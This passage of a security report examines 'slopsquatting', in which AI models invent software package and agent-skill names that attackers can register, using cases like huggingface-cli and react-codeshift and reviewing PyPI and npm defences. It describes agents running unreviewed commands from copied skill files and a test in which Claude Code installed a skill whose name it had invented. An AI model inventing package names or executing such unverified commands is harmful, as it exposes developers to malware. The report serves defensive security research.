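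The origin of the name is less clear. ShieldedStack treats it as an imitation of `events`, a module that comes with Node.js. On the OpenSourceMalware show, Gile called it a confirmed typosquat, but later in the episode McCarty used it as an example of a name that a model had invented. McCarty had noticed the package in home-made MCP servers, small programs that connect AI models to other software. Programmers may well have written these with an AI's help, but McCarty did not know how the name had got into them. A little-used package, which McCarty said was 13 years old, has almost the same name, so a person or a model could have added an "s" by mistake. McCarty offered no code that named `events-channel` before the package existed, which would be much better evidence that a model invented the name.

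Churchill (2026) reports second-hand, in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, that an AI agent did recommend the package to an engineer at Softjourn, a software firm that requires staff to check such suggestions by hand. The engineer found a project that was a few days old, with almost no downloads, and did not install it. The package was too new for the model to have learned about it in training, so the agent had either invented the name, as Churchill believes, or found the malicious package through a search. A log of the agent's searches would be enough to determine which.

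Search tools sometimes recommend malware that already exists. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Google's AI Overview suggested `@async-mutex/mutex` in January 2025. That package was a malicious imitation of the real package `async-mutex`, and the AI had not invented its name.

Some writers now use "slopsquatting" for almost any large batch of packages with odd names. OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* uses it for a batch that one attacker uploaded in 48 hours, but acknowledges that a program may have generated the names at random.

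### Where the much higher figures come from

Cloudsmith's *Slopsquatting and Typosquatting* states that 20–35% of invented Python and npm names became malicious uploads in 2023. Cloudsmith, which sells package management tools, cites only the "AI Incident Database" for this figure. The most likely source there is *Incident 731*, which covers invented package names in general and one heavily downloaded example, `huggingface-cli`, but gives no such percentage.

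Cloudsmith's percentages match those from Lanyado's experiment in June 2023. Lanyado asked ChatGPT 201 questions about Node.js, and more than 40 of the answers, about 20%, included at least one package that did not exist. For Python, it was more than 80 of 227, about 35%. The only registrations Lanyado describes are the researchers' own. Cloudsmith probably repeated these percentages, perhaps from someone else's summary, as if they measured malicious uploads.

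Churilov found 25 registrations of any kind among 2,282 names. If the 20–35% figure were correct and still held in 2026, attackers would have published malware under 456 to 799 of those names.

*Names Can Hurt* reports another high figure: about half of the invented names were already on PyPI as squats or poor imitations. The researchers' detector raised 179 warnings about packages that models had recommended. Of these, 89 were for names that were not on PyPI. The other 90 were for existing packages that a classifier flagged as suspicious, based mostly on how many maintainers a package had and whether it linked to a page on GitHub. Of those 90 warnings, 36 were for `pil`, the lowercase form of the module name of the popular image package Pillow.

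These packages are often simply old. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four of the names on PyPI and found that all four existed. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest to someone who needs `tabula-py`, a tool for extracting tables from PDF files. The `tabula` package formats plain-text tables, and its author last updated it in November 2012, ten years before ChatGPT came out.

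## How do invented names spread through documentation and agent instructions?

An invented package name that somebody copies into a set of instructions can keep attracting installations even if no model produces it again. Two researchers measured this by registering harmless placeholder packages under names that models had apparently invented. One placeholder drew more than 300 downloads a day and the other drew one to four, but the smaller figure is better evidence of a model's influence.

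### `huggingface-cli`

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, publishes the Python package `huggingface_hub`, which includes a tool that users run by typing `huggingface-cli`. According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, the correct way to install the tool is `pip install -U "huggingface_hub[cli]"`.

Models often suggested `pip install huggingface-cli`, but PyPI had no package of that name until Lanyado uploaded an empty one in December 2023. His article, *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, reports more than 30,000 "authentic" downloads in three months. To see how many downloads came from automated scanners, he also uploaded `blabladsa123`, a package nobody would install on purpose. He did not publish its download count, so nobody else can check how he separated real installations from automated ones. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an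 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts downloads of `huggingface-cli` between December and March at more than 15,000 and notes that their cause is unclear.

The people who installed the package may not have asked a model. A tool called `huggingface-cli` exists, and users could naturally guess that its package has the same name. Lightrun's *after install huggingface_hub with pip, the huggingface_cli command not found* reproduces a GitHub complaint from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, by a user who had installed `huggingface_hub` and found the command missing. The cause was a setting on the user's computer, but someone else with the same problem could easily have tried `pip install huggingface-cli` next. Homebrew's *brew install huggingface-cli* shows that the name was correct in that package manager by 2025, though that may be too late to explain Lanyado's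 downloads.

By February 2024, the wrong command was also in the published installation instructions for GraphTranslator, an Alibaba project, according to The Register's *AI hallucinates software packages and devs download them* (2024). Whoever wrote that line may have taken it from a model, copied it from another project or guessed it.

Lanyado's placeholder probably helped the mistake survive, because the wrong command now appeared to succeed. Its PyPI page, *HuggingFace integration*, had only those two words as a description, with no notice that the package was an experiment. Many users would already have had `huggingface_hub`, since about 200,000 other libraries depended on it by 2025, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* (2025). For them the `huggingface-cli` command would have worked, so they had no reason to suspect the package they had just installed was empty.

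So nobody can say what share of the 30,000 downloads came from models. PyPI's logs of failed lookups might help. If many people had requested `huggingface-cli` before ChatGPT came out, the mistake would be largely human. Hugging Face has since replaced the command with `hf`, and PyPI now lists the company's own package under that name, so people who assume the package has the same name as the command will install the right one.

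### Commands that point to packages nobody published

People make the same kind of mistake in documentation without a model's help. *npx Confusion*, by Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, describes an example from July 2025. Eriksen was following the instructions for MikroORM, a database tool, which included the command `npx mikro-orm-esm`. The command failed because npm had no package of that name. Eriksen then searched npm and GitHub for similar commands.

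The program `npx` runs commands that come with npm packages. It looks for the command on the user's computer first, and if the command isn't there, it looks on npm for a package with the same name and offers to install it. So `npx cucumber-js` works for anyone who has installed the real package, `@cucumber/cucumber`. On any other computer it requests a package called `cucumber-js`, which did not exist. People who write a tool's documentation normally have the tool installed, so they probably never see the error.

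Eriksen registered 14 such names in July 2025 and had registered 128 by January 2026. Together they drew 121,539 downloads, and three of them accounted for 79%: `openapi-generator-cli` (48,356), `cucumber-js` (32,110) and `depcruise` (15,637). Each new version of a package gets 60 to 100 downloads from security scanners and from *mirrors*, servers that keep a copy of the registry. Eriksen gives separate figures for 14 packages, which add up to 108,161. The other 114 averaged about 117 downloads each, hardly more than the scanners and mirrors would produce. (He also reports a peak of 4,236 downloads in a single day, but the chart beside this figure shows weekly totals, so it is probably a weekly peak.)

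The number of documents that contain a name poorly predicts how often people install it. Eriksen found `styleguidist` in 246 npm packages and `cucumber-js` in 28, yet `cucumber-js` had about 40 times as many downloads.

These figures make the `huggingface-cli` total look less remarkable. `openapi-generator-cli` had 3,994 downloads in one week of January 2026, while `huggingface-cli` averaged about 2,300 a week by Lanyado's count. In both cases, a real tool's command had a different name from its package, and that mismatch alone can evidently produce tens of thousands of downloads.

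### What an agent skill is

An *AI agent* is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as editing files and running commands. A *skill* is a folder of instructions that an agent follows for one kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and made it an open standard that December. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, report that several dozen products have adopted the format, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex.

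The only file that a skill must contain is `SKILL.md`. It begins with a name and a short description, followed by instructions in ordinary language, often with commands to run. The agent loads a skill in stages:

1. At startup it reads only the name and description of each installed skill.
2. When a user's request seems to match a description, it reads the full instructions.
3. If the instructions mention other files or scripts in the folder, it opens or runs them as needed.

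A skill looks like documentation, so a person may only skim it, but an agent may act on any command in it. The user typically approves a skill once, at installation, and under the standard that approval also covers later sessions and later changes to the file. Li and colleagues note that the largest public catalogues, which hold hundreds of thousands of skills, do not require a security review before publication.

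A command in a skill can also become dangerous without any change to the skill. In January 2026, researchers at the company SafeDep demonstrated this with a script that requested a Python package without specifying a version. When a reviewer inspects such a script, the package may be harmless or not exist yet. An attacker can publish a malicious version later, and the next run will install it.

### `react-codeshift`

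In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes an invented package name, `react-codeshift`, that spread through agent skills. He kept finding it while searching GitHub for `npx` commands, although no such package existed on npm. The name combines those of two real tools that rewrite code automatically, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

Eriksen traced the name `react-codeshift` to a single commit, or saved set of changes, in the GitHub repository `wshobson/agents`. The commit, dated October 17, 2025, added 47 skills that a model had written, apparently without human review. At least two of them, `react-modernization` and `dependency-upgrade`, contained `npx react-codeshift`. Eriksen has no record of the model producing the name, but the evidence that a model invented it is still better than for `huggingface-cli`, because there was no tool called `react-codeshift`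 that a person could have been thinking of.

By the time Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, it appeared in 237 repositories. Most were *forks*, copies of a whole repository under a new owner's control, and about 100 still had the file in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories. Someone had translated it into Japanese, and someone else had replaced `npx` with `bunx`, a similar program that also downloads from npm.

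Slopsquatting normally requires a model to invent the same name more than once. Here, one invention was enough because the name spread by copying. A name that a model produces only once in a million answers can reach hundreds of repositories if that answer ends up in a file that people copy.

The placeholder had about 74 downloads on its first day, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the next five. Eriksen's other placeholders typically had 60 to 100 on the first day, from mirrors and scanners, and none after that. He therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill.

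| Placeholder | Downloads | Period | Real tool with that command or package name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `openapi-generator-cli` | 48,356 | July 2025 to January 2026 | Yes, in `@openapitools/openapi-generator-cli` |
| `huggingface-cli` | Over 30,000 | Three months from December 2023 | Yes, in `huggingface_hub` |
| `react-codeshift` | About 86 | First six days | No |

Eriksen's explanation is plausible, but a download count does not show whether an agent or a person ran the command. Twelve downloads in five days are also too few to rule out a late scanner. Durnas, who also writes for Aikido, is more cautious in *What is Slopsquatting?* about the malicious package `unused-imports`, which still had 233 downloads a week in early February 2026. Durnas lists AI recommendations, other software that depends on the package, and outdated documentation as possible causes.

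If Eriksen is right, 237 repositories led to about two installations a day. Most of the copies were probably sitting unused.

### Why copies outlast the model and the correction

A model's answer disappears when the conversation ends, but a skill file keeps any invented name it contains. A newer model that would never have invented `react-codeshift` may still run the command if it loads an old copy of the skill.

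Copies of a skill can keep an invented name after the original is corrected. By March 7, 2026, the original `react-modernization` skill contained the real `jscodeshift` instead of the invented `react-codeshift`, according to Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), an automated security audit. But in July 2026, SkillsCat's *react-modernization*, a page in a public catalogue of skills, still offered a copy containing `npx react-codeshift`. That copy came from a repository last changed eight months earlier, before the correction. skills.sh's *react-modernization*, a page in another catalogue, offered the same uncorrected copy.

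Eriksen calls the spread "viral, but shallow" because he found no popular repositories among those affected. That may be true of the copies, but by June 2026 skills.sh listed about 8,800 installations of the original skill, and some 36,800 GitHub users had starred its repository. Many of those installations were presumably of the corrected version, since skills.sh first listed the skill six days after Eriksen registered the name. Without the correction, the mistake could have spread much further.

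Li and colleagues explain why even a fast removal leaves copies behind. Installing a skill copies its files to the user's computer, and the standard has no way to withdraw them. In July 2026 a malicious skill was installed more than 1.7 million times. Its hosts removed it within 12 hours of learning about it, but copies remained in other repositories, in catalogues that had duplicated the listing and on users' computers. An invented name in a skill would persist in the same way, although that attack did not depend on one.

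An invented package name is easier to make harmless than other bad instructions, because every copy points to the same package on npm, whether the command begins with `npx` or `bunx`. Eriksen protected all 237 repositories by registering `react-codeshift`, without editing any of them. The protection lasts only as long as a trustworthy owner controls the name, because the copied commands will still install whatever is published under it.

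### Models also invent the names of skills

Users often ask an agent to recommend a skill, and the agent may name one that doesn't exist. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 15,000 prompts to 12 configurations, four of standalone language models and eight of agents. They took 5,000 prompts from questions on Stack Exchange, Reddit and Hacker News. They wrote the other 10,000 from descriptions of popular published skills, so a correct answer always existed.

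The researchers looked up each recommended name in several catalogues, including SkillsMP, which lists more than 1.7 million skills. If they did not find it, they searched GitHub for a `SKILL.md` file with that name. They counted a name as invented only if both searches failed.

Every configuration invented names, at rates ranging from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 62.0% for the coding agent OpenCode running the small model Ministral-3 8B. The rate averaged 36.0% for the models alone and 36.9% for the agents. It was higher for questions from forums (43.1%) than for prompts based on real skills (29.4%), partly because many forum questions had no matching skill.

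These percentages count each distinct name once, however often a model recommends it. An agent that recommended one real skill 99 times and one invented skill once would have a rate of 50%, although only one recommendation in a hundred was wrong. Yuan and colleagues note that their rates are higher than those Spracklen and colleagues found for packages, but the two sets are not comparable because the package rates count every recommendation.

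A tool can also have a high rate of invented names while inventing very few. Claude Code recommended nothing for 90.9% of the prompts, and 81 of the 234 distinct names it produced (34.6%) were invented.

Many of the names are reasonable descriptions of a task, such as `file-system-operations`. Others are the names of things that are not skills, such as the code editor `visual-studio-code`. Of 5,669 distinct invented names, 851 (15%) matched a package on PyPI or npm. The researchers suggest that models fall back on familiar software names because most of them finished training before the skills standard was released. Claude Opus 4.7, the only one trained on text from after the standard came out, still had a rate of 36.7%.

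Web search did not solve the problem. The researchers gave a search tool to every configuration except Claude Opus 4.7 and told the models to check names before recommending them, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still had a rate of 49.4%. A search for `file-system-operations` finds many pages about file systems, which a model can easily mistake for confirmation that a skill with that name exists.

#### Repeated and shared names

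Yuan and colleagues ran 500 of the prompts ten times each on seven configurations. For each prompt that produced an invented name, they counted how many runs contained the most common one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, that name appeared in 7.8 of the ten runs on average, and in all ten for 53% of the prompts. With open-weight models, it appeared in only 1.5 to 2 runs, close to the minimum of one.

Different systems also invented the same names. For example, six models produced `classification-model-builder`. Yuan and colleagues report that 410 of the 5,669 invented names each came from at least two configurations, and that these 410 names made up 15.3% of all invented recommendations.

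The paper's totals are inconsistent, however. Its counts of distinct invented names for the 12 configurations add up to 18,338. If only 410 of the 5,669 names on its list came from more than one configuration, the sum could not exceed 10,179, even if all 12 had produced all 410. The per-configuration counts may come from an earlier or looser check than the list, in which case the rates of 6.5% to 62.0% would be too high. The finding that systems share some invented names does not depend on the exact total, but the size of the overlap is uncertain.

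Yuan and colleagues also estimate that registering the 500 most frequent names would have covered 57% of the invented recommendations in the repetition test. They measured coverage on the same answers they had picked the names from. An attacker would have to predict the answers to other people's questions, so the real coverage would probably be lower.

Finally, the researchers tested whether an agent would install a skill whose name it had invented. They published a harmless skill called `classification-model-builder` on GitHub and gave Claude Code a prompt that reliably produced the name. Claude Code recommended the skill again. When they told it to install the skill, it searched GitHub, found their repository and installed it. The researchers chose the prompt and gave the order to install, so the test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on real users.

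## Which defences at package registries have worked?

A registry can protect every user at once by refusing to let anyone register an invented name. PyPI has reviewed names that several models invent and already refuses most of them, and npm protects names inside a scope that an organisation owns. Quarantine and installation delays limit the damage from malware in popular packages, but both depend on somebody noticing the malware, and a package with an invented name may have few users to notice it. Reserved prefixes on PyPI and the use of failed-lookup logs are still proposals.

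### How PyPI and npm screen new names

When someone uploads a package under a new name, PyPI's software runs six checks. A developer's post on kelaenderkoe.pages.dev traces them through the source code:

1. The name may contain only letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores.
2. It must not match a module that comes with Python.
3. It must not match an existing project, ignoring capital letters and treating dots, dashes and underscores as the same character.
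4. It must not be on a list of prohibited names that PyPI's administrators maintain.
5. It must not match an existing project after the software deletes all dots, dashes and underscores, changes every "l" and "i" to "1", and changes every "o" to "0".
6. It must not be a common typing error for one of the 200 or so projects that other packages rely on most.

The fifth check targets look-alike spellings, but it also protects against a mistake that models can easily make. It converts both `bloom-filter` and `BloomFilter` to `b100mf11ter`, so nobody can register the first while the second exists. A developer whose model adds the hyphen gets an error message instead of an attacker's package.

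The invented name `pyyamlplus` would probably pass the registry's name checks. It becomes `pyyam1p1us`, which doesn't match PyYAML's `pyyam1`, and four extra letters are too many to count as a typing error. Only the prohibited list could stop it, and only if an administrator had already added the name.

Outsiders can't read PyPI's list of prohibited names. In the forum thread *Checking if a package name is allowed or forbidden/reserved on PyPI*, a developer wanted a name that no project on PyPI was using, but PyPI would not accept it and the developer found no way to look up the reason. Someone running `pip install` can't tell a prohibited name from an unregistered one.

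The sixth check is typosquatting detection, which PyPI (2025) lists among that year's new security measures. It covers so few projects that many names close to existing ones get through. In another thread, *Typo squatting on PyPI*, a user reports reserving `automta` even though a package called `automat` exists.

npm tightened its rules after an attack in 2017. Someone published `crossenv`, an imitation of the popular tool `cross-env`, and more than 700 computers downloaded it before anyone caught it, according to *typosquatting in package managers* (2025). npm's *New Package Moniker rules* announced the change. Nobody can now publish a new package whose name matches an existing one once the punctuation is gone. With `react-native` taken, for example, npm rejects `react_native` and even `re.a_ct-native`, as lirantaldotcom.vercel.app explains. npm can also detect typosquats and block their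 publication, according to a Chinese translation of its security guidance, *威胁和缓解措施*.

Despite these defences, Eriksen was able to register `react-codeshift`, which blends two names but matches neither. Eriksen also registered `cucumber-js` and the other command names, because a rule that compares new package names with existing ones can't catch a command that nobody has published as a package.

### The one direct test

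In April 2026, Churilov sent the shared names to PyPI's security team and Socket, which reviewed whether an outsider could register them. Their review is the only direct evidence of how many names invented by models the registries' rules stop.

PyPI's team reported that its prohibited list and spelling rules left 41 names open to registration. Churilov originally counted 109 PyPI names and a later count found 121, so these defences blocked between 62% and 66% of them. Socket judged that 12 of the 18 npm names were open. Of the other six, four were in Ember's scope, one belonged to an already published package, and one was a placeholder npm had left after removing malware.

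PyPI did better on these lists, but the comparison is rough because PyPI's team knew its own prohibited names, while Socket, an outside company, may not know everything that npm blocks. Churilov also tried to reach npm, but its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and its support portal pointed to a bug-bounty programme. Churilov registered no packages, so nobody has tested the 12 names by trying to upload one.

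The PyPI figure is also uncertain because Churilov later removed 33 of the 121 names, mostly because they came from correct code, and PyPI's team had not said which 41 were open. Of the remaining 88 names, the number open could be anywhere from eight (9%), if all 33 removed names were open, to 41 (47%), if all 33 were blocked. Even at 47%, PyPI blocks more than half of the names that all five models invent.

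The reviews may also have prevented some registrations. PyPI's team has had the list since April 29. If it then prohibited the 41 open names, that would help explain why strangers registered almost none of the names that later became public.

### Why similarity filters miss so many inventions

Names that are one character away from a registered package make up more than half of the shared PyPI names but less than a third of the shared npm names:

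| Kind of name | PyPI names | npm names | Mentions by the five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character from a registered package | 49 | 5 | 1,571 |
| Inside an npm scope that an organisation owns | 0 | 4 | 148 |
| Neither | 39 | 7 | 980 |

If both registries rejected every new name that is one character away from an existing one, the 46 names in the last row, which account for 36% of the mentions, could still be registered. The filter would block a smaller share of invented names in general, because the shared names are much closer to real ones than those that Spracklen and colleagues collected in 2024.

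Such a filter would also reject names from many honest developers, because the registries are so crowded that almost any short name resembles an existing one. PyPI's check avoids this by comparing new names with only about 200 projects, but most of the 49 near-misses on PyPI presumably resemble packages outside that group.

PyPI's developers have argued for years about where to draw this line. *Reduce Typosquatting Harm via Social Distancing for Top PyPI Packages* (jspeed-meyers, 2021) proposed blocking any new name within two edits of one of the 1,000 most downloaded packages, because 18 of 40 documented attacks on PyPI had used a name that close to the target's. A maintainer replied that PyPI had already tried a tool that merely reported similar names and had withdrawn it as "far too noisy". Developers like short names, which resemble one another by chance.

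Another participant suggested letting the limit grow with the length of the name. For a new name of n characters, PyPI would reject anything within

min(⌈n / 5⌉, 3)

edits of a popular package, where ⌈n / 5⌉ means n divided by five and rounded up. A five-letter name would have to differ by at least two edits, and a name of 11 or more letters by at least four. This would cut the false alarms among short names. But `pyyamlplus` has ten letters, so its limit would be two edits, and it is four away from PyYAML. A name that a model builds by adding a sensible word to a real one will usually escape any limit that developers could tolerate.

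### Names that belong to an organisation

Scopes protect names without any check for similarity. Churilov lists several packages that models invented inside real npm scopes, including `@opentelemetry/auto` and `@dbml/sql-to-dbml`. Neither package exists, and only the owner of each scope can publish the package, no matter how plausible its name is or how many models repeat it.

Scopes do not protect against a model inventing the scope itself, because the first person to claim that scope owns it. Attackers can also create scopes that look official. For example, the malicious package `@async-mutex/mutex` used a scope named after the real, unscoped package `async-mutex`.

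Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, makes it harder for attackers to register package names that a model has invented, because it ties names to internet domains. Before using names that begin with `com.example`, a publisher must prove control of `example.com`, usually by adding a code to the domain's public records. A model can still invent a package under a real company's domain, but a stranger can't register it. If the model also invents the domain, an attacker might be able to buy it, though buying a domain costs money and leaves a trail that opening a free npm account does not.

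PyPI has no scopes. *PEP 752*, a proposal under discussion among Python developers, would let an organisation reserve a prefix, so that only its members could register new names beginning that way. One participant in the discussion argued that a prefix would protect anyone who can "at least type the first word correctly". If Hugging Face had reserved the prefix `huggingface-` in 2023, Lanyado could not have registered `huggingface-cli`. The proposal would not stop anyone from registering invented names that don't begin with a reserved prefix, such as `pyyamlplus`.

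### Quarantine and removal

Until 2024, PyPI's administrators dealt with malicious packages mainly by deleting them. Deletion is very hard to undo, so they first had to be sure a package was malicious. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes a faster alternative. An administrator can hide a suspect project so that installers cannot find it and its owner cannot change it, and can restore it if the report was wrong. Between August and December 2024 the administrators quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one, after its owner fixed a breach of the rules on unreadable code.

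PyPI has since automated part of this. Reports from trusted researchers carry extra weight, and enough of them trigger a quarantine without an administrator. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers two popular packages that attackers took over in March. PyPI automatically quarantined the malicious releases of `telnyx` 3 hours and 42 minutes after upload. The malicious releases of `litellm` stayed up for 2 hours and 32 minutes, during which people and automated systems downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

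In 2025 PyPI processed over 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. This is quick for a registry that gains 700 to 800 projects a day and where, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, one full-time employee handles safety with help from volunteers and outside researchers. But these times are measured from when somebody makes a report. Thirteen users reported `litellm`, which has 15 to 20 million installations a week. A package that only a few people install, because a chatbot suggested it, may go unreported for much longer.

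An incident in 2025 gives some idea of that delay. According to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025), someone opened more than 250 accounts with addresses from one email provider and began creating empty projects on June 26. PyPI's administrators learned of it twelve days later, on July 8, when a user reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a project that did not exist. By then the accounts had created 1,497 projects, and they added 28 more before PyPI removed all the projects and blocked new registrations from the provider.

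PyPI's post describes what the user saw as slopsquatting, but suggests that many of the names came from the commands of popular projects, the same gap that Eriksen exploited on npm. The projects registered under these names contained no code, so automated scanners had nothing malicious to find. If the same person had uploaded malware, scanners might have caught it much sooner.

The security company ReversingLabs detected 891 cases of malware on PyPI in 2025, down from 1,575 the year before, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). PyPI's defences may have contributed to the fall, but attackers may simply have preferred npm, which accounted for 90% of the malicious packages in the same report.

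### What remains after a removal

Models can keep suggesting a deleted package, so what the registry does with the name matters. npm often replaces the package with a harmless placeholder. In the text on this *security-holder*, npm explains that the original "contained malicious code" and that it published the placeholder to protect users.

These placeholders already protect people who install packages that models suggest. Churilov's models suggested 13 npm names that npm had replaced with placeholders, and anyone who installed one would have got an empty package instead of malware.

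Some holding packages offer less protection. On the *Security holding package* page for one formerly occupied name, npm says it is holding on to the name, "but loosely", and will probably give it to anyone who asks. A placeholder also doesn't always mean that there was malware. Socket reported that in 2026 a bug in npm's tools attached security placeholders to several legitimate packages with one-character names.

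PyPI's administrators often prohibit a package's name when they remove the package. Trying to install a prohibited name produces an error, so a developer or an agent can see that something is wrong with the name. A placeholder package prevents harm, but it installs successfully and gives the invented name a page, a version number and a download count.

PyPI stopped attackers from using the package name `ntlk` by prohibiting it. The name is a misspelling of `nltk`, a popular language-processing toolkit, and a security researcher had registered it so that anyone who typed it would see a message giving the correct name. chris.partridge.tech's *typosquatting nltk on pypi* reports 28,839 installations in about seven months, from 10,938 internet addresses. Unlike most download figures, these exclude mirrors, because the package sent a signal only when somebody ran its installer. PyPI then removed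 the package and prohibited the name, so people who still type `ntlk`, as some presumably do, now get an error.

### Registering the name first

Before its removal, `ntlk` was an example of *defensive registration*, in which somebody claims a risky name so that an attacker can't. The method can work for years. In 2011 Will Leinweber registered `bundle` in the Ruby registry, where the real tool is called `bundler`. The package only installs `bundler`, and people have downloaded it 8 million times. The maintainers of the machine-learning package `torch` hold the name `pytorch` on PyPI, and Yandex, the Russian technology company, registered more than 2,200 names after attacks on its own packages, according to Veracode's *a pypi typosquatting campaign post mortem*.

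These people were protecting names close to their own projects or to an obvious typing error. Names invented by models are harder to cover because there are so many of them. In May 2026, a group called SquatGuard tried to cover one family of names, `mcp-` followed by an ordinary noun, which a model might suggest to someone connecting an AI system to other software. Its members registered many of these names on PyPI and explained why in a forum thread, *Slopsquatting for the common good*.

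Most of the replies were critical. One developer, who had once tried the same thing, pointed out that mass registration breaks PyPI's rules and said the group should have asked the administrators to prohibit the names. Another objected that anyone with a genuine project called `mcp-something` would now have to persuade SquatGuard to hand over the name, and that an attacker could try the same. SquatGuard replied that it wanted to protect newcomers before attackers noticed the opportunity, and was willing to pass the job to an institution.

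The critics of placeholders have the better argument when the registry will cooperate, because an attacker could take over the account that holds a placeholder. The researcher behind `ntlk` now recommends going to PyPI's security team instead. But PyPI's administrators won't act against every suspicious name. In the thread about typosquats, one of them asked users to stop reporting harmless look-alikes such as `nuumpy` as malware, and explained that PyPI judges projects by "what they are today, not what they may become". Someone outside the registry who is worried about an invented name may therefore have to either register it themselves or leave it for anyone to register.

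npm's *Dispute Resolution* policy lets a project request a name that people might confuse with its own, though npm doesn't guarantee a transfer. The policy would not have helped Eriksen with `react-codeshift`, because no project of that name existed to make the request.

### Waiting a few days before installing

Installers can also refuse packages published too recently, which PyPI calls a *dependency cooldown*. If a developer sets a three-day delay, the installer ignores anything newer than that, giving researchers time to find malware and the registry time to remove it. The Python installer uv already supports this, and PyPI announced in April 2026 that pip would follow that month. npm has introduced a similar setting called `minimumReleaseAge`, according to a headline on Socket's *dependency-confusion-example* page. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security*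 reports that GitHub has made three days a default, on the grounds that most attacks of this kind are over by then.

A three-day delay on new releases would have kept out the malicious versions of both `litellm` and `telnyx`. It is much less certain to stop a slopsquatter, who can publish a package and wait. `events-channel` was still on npm six weeks after its publisher opened an account. A three-day delay would no longer have blocked it by the time most people were offered it.

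A delay still helps when automated scanners find the malware in a new package before any victim does. This happens often, because researchers scan new uploads whether or not anyone is using them. A delay also shortens the period when the package is both installable and undetected. No study has measured how much either effect matters for invented names.

Two related measures protect existing packages but do not stop attackers from registering new ones. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) describes a PyPI rule that prevents an attacker with a project's stolen credentials from adding a malicious file to an old release. A lock file records the exact contents of every package a program uses, which prevents unexpected changes later. But if the first package installed under an invented name is malicious, the lock file will record that version, and later installations will use it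 too.

### What trusted publishing proves

An unfamiliar package on PyPI may have signs that look like endorsements. *Trusted publishing* lets a service such as GitHub upload a package with a key that expires almost at once, so attackers have no permanent password to steal. The upload can also include an *attestation*, a signed record of where the file came from. More than 50,000 projects now use trusted publishing, and 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation.

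According to PyPI's *mcp-verify* (2026) page, PyPI has verified that this exact file "originated from the publisher listed below", but it does not audit the packages it distributes. The attestation shows who built the file. This is very useful to someone who knows who should have built it, because a fake release of a Hugging Face package would not come from Hugging Face's repository.

An invented name has no rightful publisher to check an attestation against, so an attacker can create a GitHub repository, publish `pyyamlplus` from it and receive a valid attestation. One of SquatGuard's placeholders, `mcp-clean`, has both trusted publishing and an attestation, although it exists only to occupy a name that a model might make up.

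The signature doesn't guarantee safe contents, even for a well-known package. On August 28, 2026, an attacker published ten malicious versions of `@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen`, which has 671,000 downloads a month. SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again* (2026) explains that the project's release process ran whenever anyone commented "npm publish" on a proposed change. The process then ran the code in that change, and that code could request a valid publishing key. This let the attacker publish under the package's genuine identity without stealing a password. The malicious versions were available for about three hours.

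### Failed lookups and other untried ideas

A registry could use its logs of failed lookups to find the nonexistent package names people request most often, and reserve them before an attacker does. The idea predates chatbots. In 2016 Nikolai Tschacher, then a student, uploaded harmless packages with misspelled names, and more than 17,000 computers ran them. LWN reports that he also collected wrong names from the command histories on those computers and used some of them successfully in a second round. One of the resulting recommendations was that registries analyse their server logs.

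Tschacher's second round is the best evidence for the proposal, since it showed that when a name had failed for some users, others would install a package registered under it. Downloads of later placeholders suggest which invented names the logs would reveal. `openapi-generator-cli` and `ntlk`, which had about 135 installations a day, would presumably have stood out as failed requests before anyone registered them, but `react-codeshift`, with its handful of downloads, would not. On a registry like PyPI, which answers 81,000 requests a second, a threshold low enough to catch such a name would also catch a huge number of typing errors and automated probes.

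If the logs leaked, they would also expose the names of companies' private packages. And a name appears in them only after somebody has tried to install it, by which time an attacker who queries models directly can already have registered it. Lists like the one Churilov sent to PyPI avoid this delay because they are compiled from the models' output, so the registry can block a name before any developer asks for it.

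Python developers have also discussed having PyPI itself delay the release of new names, in the thread *PyPi Typo-squatting*. Supporters thought this would help when someone uploads hundreds of packages over a weekend. Sceptics replied that PyPI receives too many new projects for people to review each one, so the release would have to be automatic, and the delay would add little unless scanners found something in the meantime.

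PyPI has adopted neither idea. Its blog announcements from the second half of 2026 cover topics such as file formats, email addresses and the length of version numbers, and none introduces a rule aimed at names that models invent.

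## How many non-existent references are in the scholarly record, and what stops them?

PyPI can refuse to register an invented package name, but no registry approves the references in a paper, so a reference to a work that nobody wrote stays in unless a moderator, reviewer or editor removes it. The two largest audits, both from May 2026, show that such references became much more common from mid-2024. But for biomedical papers in late 2025, one audit implies about 24 times as many as the other, probably because the two teams could check different references.

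### The rise in titles that match nothing

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers come from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central (PMC). The first three hold preprints, which are papers that authors post before peer review. arXiv covers mostly physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv covers biology, and SSRN covers the social sciences and law. PMC is a free archive of biomedical journal articles, from which the researchers took a random 10% sample.

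Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, describe how they checked each reference that had a title:

1. They searched for the title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large open indexes, and allowed for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of references.
2. They used a language model to remove references to news articles, reports and other non-academic works, and to correct titles that software had misread. After a second search, 1.54% of references still had no match.
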